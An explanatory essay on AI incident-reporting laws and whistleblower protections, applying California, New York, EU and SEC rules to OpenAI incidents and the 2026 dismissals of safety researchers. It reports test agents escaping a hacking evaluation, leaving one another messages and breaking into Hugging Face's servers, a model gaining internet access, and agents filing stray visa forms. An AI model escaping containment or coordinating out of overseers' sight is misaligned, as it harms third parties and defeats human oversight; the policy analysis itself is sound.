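U.S. labs rarely have to tell the government about a security incident unless someone gets hurt or investors would want to know. California has required reports of the most serious AI incidents since January 2026, but it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face break-in counted as one. Employees have more protection than in 2024 if they report a serious danger to a manager or a public authority. They have much less protection if they report it to the press or an outside evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that involved such outside contacts.

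### Four sets of reporting rules

This section covers four sets of rules. California's are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's are in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; the law firm Davis Polk (2026) summarises the final version. The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice for companies, which spells out the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The fourth set is a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States.

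| | What a company must report | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | Only anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents, including ones a developer reasonably believes have happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report on AI safety | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
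| EU AI Act and code | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Not as a rule | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SEC rule | Cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors | The SEC, in a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Yes | No fixed sum; the SEC can sue |

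SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
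- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, as LawAI, a research group on AI law, points out. If someone stole a copy of a lab's best model, the lab would therefore not have to report it to California unless somebody was injured. The duty also covers only frontier models, which SB 53 defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models, however capable they are. Developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less must report too, but the penalties apply only to larger ones.

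New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York's main improvement is a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but legislators won back the 72-hour limit, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They also got her to accept that the 72 hours start once a lab reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which is useful because a lab usually suspects an incident well before it can prove one. In exchange, New York dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The bill originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

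The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some respects. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, and gives companies five days to report them after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must follow the Act but not the code's deadlines.

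The SEC's rule is the only one in the table that makes individual incidents public. It covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them, so a lab whose model breaks into someone else's network may have nothing to file. The company makes the first judgment about whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule already covered Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, and now also covers Anthropic, because its shares trade publicly.

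### Three incidents under the four rules

The next table applies each rule to three incidents at OpenAI, as if the rule had been in force at the time and OpenAI had been a listed company.

| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies material from the staff forum, 2023 | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if material |
| Hacktron enters staff accounts, July 2026 | No | No | Probably not | Probably not material |
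| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, within five days | Yes, if material |

The forum breach doesn't meet California's test for a reportable incident, because the hacker neither reached the models nor injured anyone. Ordinary breach-notification laws wouldn't have required OpenAI to disclose it either, since they mostly protect personal data and the hacker took no information about customers. Under the SEC's rule, OpenAI would have had to decide whether investors would care that the hacker had copied details of its technology. They might well have, because the company's value depends on that technology.

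Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code, but they reported their own intrusion and OpenAI fixed the flaw the same day. A hostile intruder with the same access would have been much more dangerous, but California still wouldn't have required a report unless someone was hurt.

Whether SB 53 covers the Hugging Face case depends on the fourth item in its list. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls. They also left one another messages in a software store and took control of it, but a court would have to decide whether this was deception or just forbidden behaviour. The law makes an exception for evaluations only under the fourth item, and only if the evaluation was designed to provoke the deception. That is narrower than the description by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which says SB 53 covers incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure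 hacking skill, and the agents were not supposed to escape from it, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. The break-in killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, but the legal test is how much risk the behaviour revealed. Agents that can work together to enter another company's servers without human direction are at least some evidence of a higher risk. LawAI considers it "far from clear" that the incident was reportable. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

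A duty to report would not have sped up the first announcement. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the European code's 25 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI's later technical report also included far more than California requires, which is the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

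A regulator could still have asked questions that OpenAI's chosen investigators could not. METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew, and when. That is the main question about the June alert, after which staff let the test continue.

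### Filings and lawsuits

The public can't tell how many incidents labs have reported under SB 53. Labs file reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The first yearly report of anonymised totals is due from 1 January 2027. Geo News reported in October that OpenAI had separately said it notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access tied to its systems. OpenAI added that a notice did not necessarily mean its agents had seen confidential information.

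The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns the law's requirement that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, not incident reporting. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

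OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but the case exposes a weakness in the law. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from making them vague, because a vague rule is hard to break. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but under other laws. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He also alleges at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

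OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also had break-ins, but that supports suing more companies more than it supports dropping the case against OpenAI.

Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size, though a court could count many more violations. Bonta is also seeking a more important remedy, an order requiring OpenAI to secure its testing environments and monitor its agents. He has not yet proved any of his allegations.

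### Attempts to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal, which would require labs to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits that description. The rule would also require OpenAI's rivals to pay for monitoring that OpenAI was already building, which is not in itself a reason to oppose it.

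On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They add no duty to report incidents. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work:

- Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.
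- SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations.

Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor. Paying for an audit may help a lab somewhat in court, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, directs officials to publish the criteria for the higher tier by May 2027 and to start registering auditors by December 2027. Under the White House Accord, companies must hire auditors by the end of 2026, so those auditors will start work before California has a register to check them against.

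In the same order, Governor Newsom asked officials how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of regulation wanted a lower threshold so that labs would have to report cases like that summer's hackings. In November, the officials recommended wider reporting, compulsory outside testing at every stage of a model's life, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

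In September, Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) pointed out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called such reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mechanism for checking compliance and no penalty. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after President Trump created it on 4 October.

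Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website during tests between May and August 2026. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic informed the department. The episode hurt no one and would fall well outside SB 53, but it would be useful for a government to know about it, because agents that fill in official forms by mistake could do harm on another site.

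### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

Laws that require companies to report incidents depend partly on employees, who may be the only people able to say that a company has failed to report something. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing employees from speaking. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that they had to promise never to criticise the company and could not reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his.

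Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI powers to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was responsible for them either way. Within days, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

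The threat may have silenced people even though OpenAI never carried it out, because anyone who spoke would have risked losing most of their savings if the company did. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had also discouraged staff from going to federal regulators, The Washington Post reported. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

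In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that creating many of the risks from AI was not yet illegal. SB 53, passed in 2025, grants part of what they asked for.

| What the letter asked companies to do | What SB 53 provides |
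|---|---|
| Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks | Bans rules and contracts that stop safety staff from telling certain officials and managers |
| Give staff an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous route inside large labs, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors |
| Support a culture of open criticism | Nothing specific |
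| Not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed | Nothing specific |

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Other staff must rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of existing laws.

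An employee who sues has a fair chance of winning. They must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief, such as blocking a punishment while the case continues, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

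The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of report than SB 53. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and they could report security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology. A warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo to OpenAI's board would fall much more clearly under this bill than under SB 53, which focuses on mass casualties and very large losses.

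### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. The company said on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background was a disagreement about how future models should reason. Current models write out many of their intermediate steps, so people and monitoring systems can read them. That summer, AI researchers discussed newer designs that would think for longer and write less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, argued in a draft proposal that companies should avoid these designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.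 He said he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. They communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

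On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a week later. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

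OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it would not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It gives no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

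The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for their safety work. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI thought he talked too much to outside safety groups. He believed the company had put its near-term corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

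Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so outsiders have little idea what the problem was.

The two sides haven't published enough to confirm either account. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding a leak about an unreleased design, and disappearing messages would make that harder. But many people in technology use them as a basic security precaution, and once the messages are gone, the researchers can't use them to prove their innocence. OpenAI's explanation for its public silence is reasonable. But the researchers say the company also gave them nothing in writing about what they had mishandled,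 and the explanation doesn't cover that.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record with earlier departures. He accepted that the facts could range from a pretext for firing whistleblowers to misconduct that no company could tolerate. A poor record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it doesn't show what happened this time.

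SB 53 would give the three only partial protection. It covers warnings to managers, so Korbak and Balesni could try to show that their internal warnings described a specific catastrophic danger and contributed to their dismissal. It does not list METR or Greenblatt as protected recipients. An employee who tells an outside evaluator something important therefore depends on the company's rules for protection, even when the company invited the evaluator.

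In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic has adopted at least part of such a rule. It tells staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except for categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. A rule like this might have prevented some of the trouble at OpenAI, although the exception covers the subject Balesni was worried about.

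Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. But the assessors will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them, and Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid.

### Robinson's case for culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in late September 2026, shortly before the dismissals. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an article for The Atlantic, he blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism", according to Geo News. He also wrote there, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that specific rules and new laws would not be enough and that "we need to talk about culture".

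Robinson used "culture" to mean the habits of industries where one mistake can kill many people. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that ordinary human error would not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he never met a colleague in his three and a half years at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also argued that nobody yet knows how to make models behave well when unobserved, and that labs need new science before they build much more capable ones.

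Joshua Achiam, who had worked with Robinson at OpenAI, called the central criticism "substantial and correct". thezvi agreed that people determined to get around a rule will succeed, but thought even the culture Robinson wanted would not be enough for AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI's record that year partly supports Robinson. In September, its staff hesitated for hours before stopping a model that had gained access to the internet, although the company already had a procedure for pausing such work. A stricter rule might not have made them more willing to interrupt an important training run.

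Rules can help build a safety culture. Airlines and nuclear operators have strong safety habits partly because regulators inspect them, require reports and can shut them down. A clear legal duty can also change a lab's behaviour quickly. SB 53 probably helped get Astra's safety report published on time, but it let the company decide how long outside testing would last.

### When secrecy is justified

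Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and publishing a new design helps competitors, including any with weaker safeguards. California's legislators exempted incident reports from the public-records law for a similar reason. They found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Most of these reasons weaken with time. Once a lab has repaired a flaw, it can usually reveal when the incident happened, how long it went unnoticed and who was affected without helping anyone repeat it. SB 53 sets no date after which an incident report becomes public. Its rules for labs' published safety documents are better. A lab can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.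 The same rules would suit incident reports.

A company can withhold information from the public and still share it with others in confidence. In 2023 OpenAI could have told the FBI about the forum breach without revealing anything to competitors. An independent lawyer could review the evidence behind the October dismissals and report only whether it supports OpenAI's account. A reviewer bound to secrecy poses a much smaller risk than publication, so a company that refuses even confidential review is harder to believe when it cites security.

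Confidential reporting can still inform the public, as it does in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes the names and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. American regulators generally don't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. California will also remove names from its yearly report, but it will combine the incidents into totals, so readers may learn how many there were but not what went wrong.
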